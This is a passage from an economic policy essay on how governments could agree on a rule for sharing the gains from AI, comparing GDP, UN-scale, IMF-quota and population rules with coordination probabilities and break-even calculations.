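If governments reach no agreement, each country keeps the profits, wages and taxes that AI already brings it. Nobody has to propose this arrangement or guess that others will choose it, because each state enforces its own tax and property laws.

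Unlike the players in Schelling's $100 problem, the party with the largest share loses nothing if the talks fail. Shares of computing power give a rough idea of how the gains would be divided, though foreigners own some stock in American companies and people everywhere benefit from using AI models.

Suppose the gains would total G without an agreement and H with one, and the United States would get 75 percent of G. A US government that cared only about national income would accept division by GDP only if 0.261H > 0.75G, so the agreement would have to nearly triple the gains (H > 2.9G). For the UN scale, H would have to be 3.4 times G, for IMF quotas 4.3 times, and for population about 18 times. China, with 15 percent of G, would accept the UN scale even if the agreement shrank the total by almost a quarter.

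An agreement could increase the total gains by preventing a trade war or persuading other countries to supply minerals, electricity and customers more readily, but it is unlikely to triple them. So if all the gains from AI are to be divided, there may be no rule on the list that every party prefers to no agreement.

### What rivalry costs

Now suppose that all the parties do want to share, but have to choose a rule independently. Each picks one rule with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Two parties both pick the first rule with probability 0.64 and both pick the second with probability 0.04, so they match 68 percent of the time. With n parties, the match probability is

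M = 0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ.

| Number of parties | Chance that all pick the same rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

Each of five parties would have to pick the more popular rule with a probability of about 87 percent for all five to match half the time. For the 193 members of the UN, the probability would have to be 99.6 percent.

Even these odds are optimistic, because they apply only if every party leans towards the same rule. If each of the five parties in the first table instead chose GDP as a compromise half the time and its own favourite the other half, all five would match only once in 32 attempts.

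Voting would make agreement far easier. If three votes out of five could bind everyone, the rule that each party picks with probability 0.8 would win about 94 percent of the time. This is roughly how the UN scale survived Russia's objection. But a majority at the UN can't make the United States hand over its companies' profits, and at the IMF the United States can block a new formula alone.

### Narrowing the field

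The simplest way to improve the odds is to have fewer parties. The United States and China had about 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, so an agreement between the two would cover most of what there is to share. The UN scale would leave them only about 42 percent between them, and a division by GDP about 43 percent. If they could settle the matter alone, they would have little reason to choose a rule that includes everyone else.

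Alternatively, a government or company could go first by giving away some of its gains. It would choose the rule, and the others would know which one to copy. If each of the other four parties follows with probability 0.9, all five end up with the same rule about 66 percent of the time, twice the rate for independent choices. The party with the most to give is best placed to go first. Among the rules that involve any sharing, the United States does best with GDP, so it might well favour that rule if it went first.

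A mediator could also suggest a rule, as in Schelling's problem about the lost $16, but the IMF's experience is discouraging. In 1999 it asked eight outside experts, led by the economist Richard Cooper, to review its quota formulas. They recommended a single formula with two variables, GDP and variability. IMF staff then examined several alternatives and chose, as a "neutral" starting point, weights that reproduced the existing quotas of broad groups of countries. The formula that members agreed on in 2008 has four variables. Schelling's players would have lost the whole $16 if they had ignored the mediator, whereas the IMF's members simply kept their existing quotas. Governments with large AI industries could likewise ignore a mediator and largely keep what they have.

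Countries would give up much less under a rule that covered only a small share of the gains. If they pooled 5 percent and kept the rest, the United States would end up with 72.6 percent of all the gains if the pool were divided by GDP, and 71.5 percent if it were divided by population. The choice of rule would change the United States' share by about one percentage point, compared with 22 if all the gains were divided. The United States would break even if the agreement raised the total gains by 3 to 5 percent, which is much more plausible than tripling them.

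India would still get about five times as much if the 5 percent pool were divided by population rather than GDP, 0.9 percent of all the gains instead of 0.2 percent. It would therefore have good reason to hold out for population, while the United States, the country best able to refuse, would have little at stake. That could make equal shares per person easier to agree on for a small pool than for all the gains. The United States might still object, since the rule governments used for the first 5 percent would be the obvious precedent if they later decided to share more.
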